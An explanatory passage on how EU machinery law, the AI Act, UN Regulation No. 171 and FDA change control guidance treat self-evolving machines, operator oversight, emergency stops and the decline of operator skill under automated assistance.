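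The AI Act's technical requirements no longer apply directly to industrial robots, because the Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of the annex. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organization that follows occupational risks, explains that the European Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028. How well those requirements protect operators will depend on their wording.

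The existing machinery law already has more to say about learning machines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It excludes cars, and machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. For machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning that their behaviour can change after sale, it includes several relevant requirements:

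- The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that are foreseeable, at the time of sale, from the machine's intended evolution.
- The control system must prevent changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes made while the machine is learning.
- The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times to keep it safe.
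- Where relevant, the machine must communicate what it is going to do, and why, in a way that operators can understand.

The regulation also requires an emergency stop that works at all times in every operating mode, with exceptions for hand-held and hand-guided portable machines and for machines where a stop would not reduce the risk. Manufacturers must keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload, but only to show the authorities that the machine complies. That rule does not give operators the right to restore an old version.

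The regulation also requires machines to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which is hard to reconcile with designs that depend on an operator watching a reliable machine all day. Users must be able to test safety functions where applicable, but a machine could pass such a test even as the operator's own skill declined. Although the regulation does not say so explicitly, a regulator could argue that this decline is a foreseeable hazard that belongs in the risk assessment, since research has described how assistance can weaken skill.

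For cars, UN Regulation No. 171 on driver control assistance systems took effect in 2024. It covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged and escalate its warnings if not, and the driver must be able to override the system. Manufacturers must also monitor and report safety-related events in use. Of these texts, this regulation comes closest to requiring observation of the driver and car together over time, but event reports do not repeatedly test the driver's ability to take over. Measures of engagement can also mislead. Tesla drivers, for example, learned to silence their cars' reminders by nudging the wheel.

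In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including powered wheelchairs and many neural interfaces. Under its guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalized in December 2024, a manufacturer can seek advance approval for specified changes to AI software. The plan describes the changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The guidance is not binding and focuses on the performance of the updated device.

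A manufacturer could still include joint tests in such a plan. Before releasing an update to a prosthetic arm, for example, it could give the new version to people who had used the old one for six months and compare how quickly they reversed a wrong movement with each version. A test with new users would miss problems caused by habits formed with the old version.
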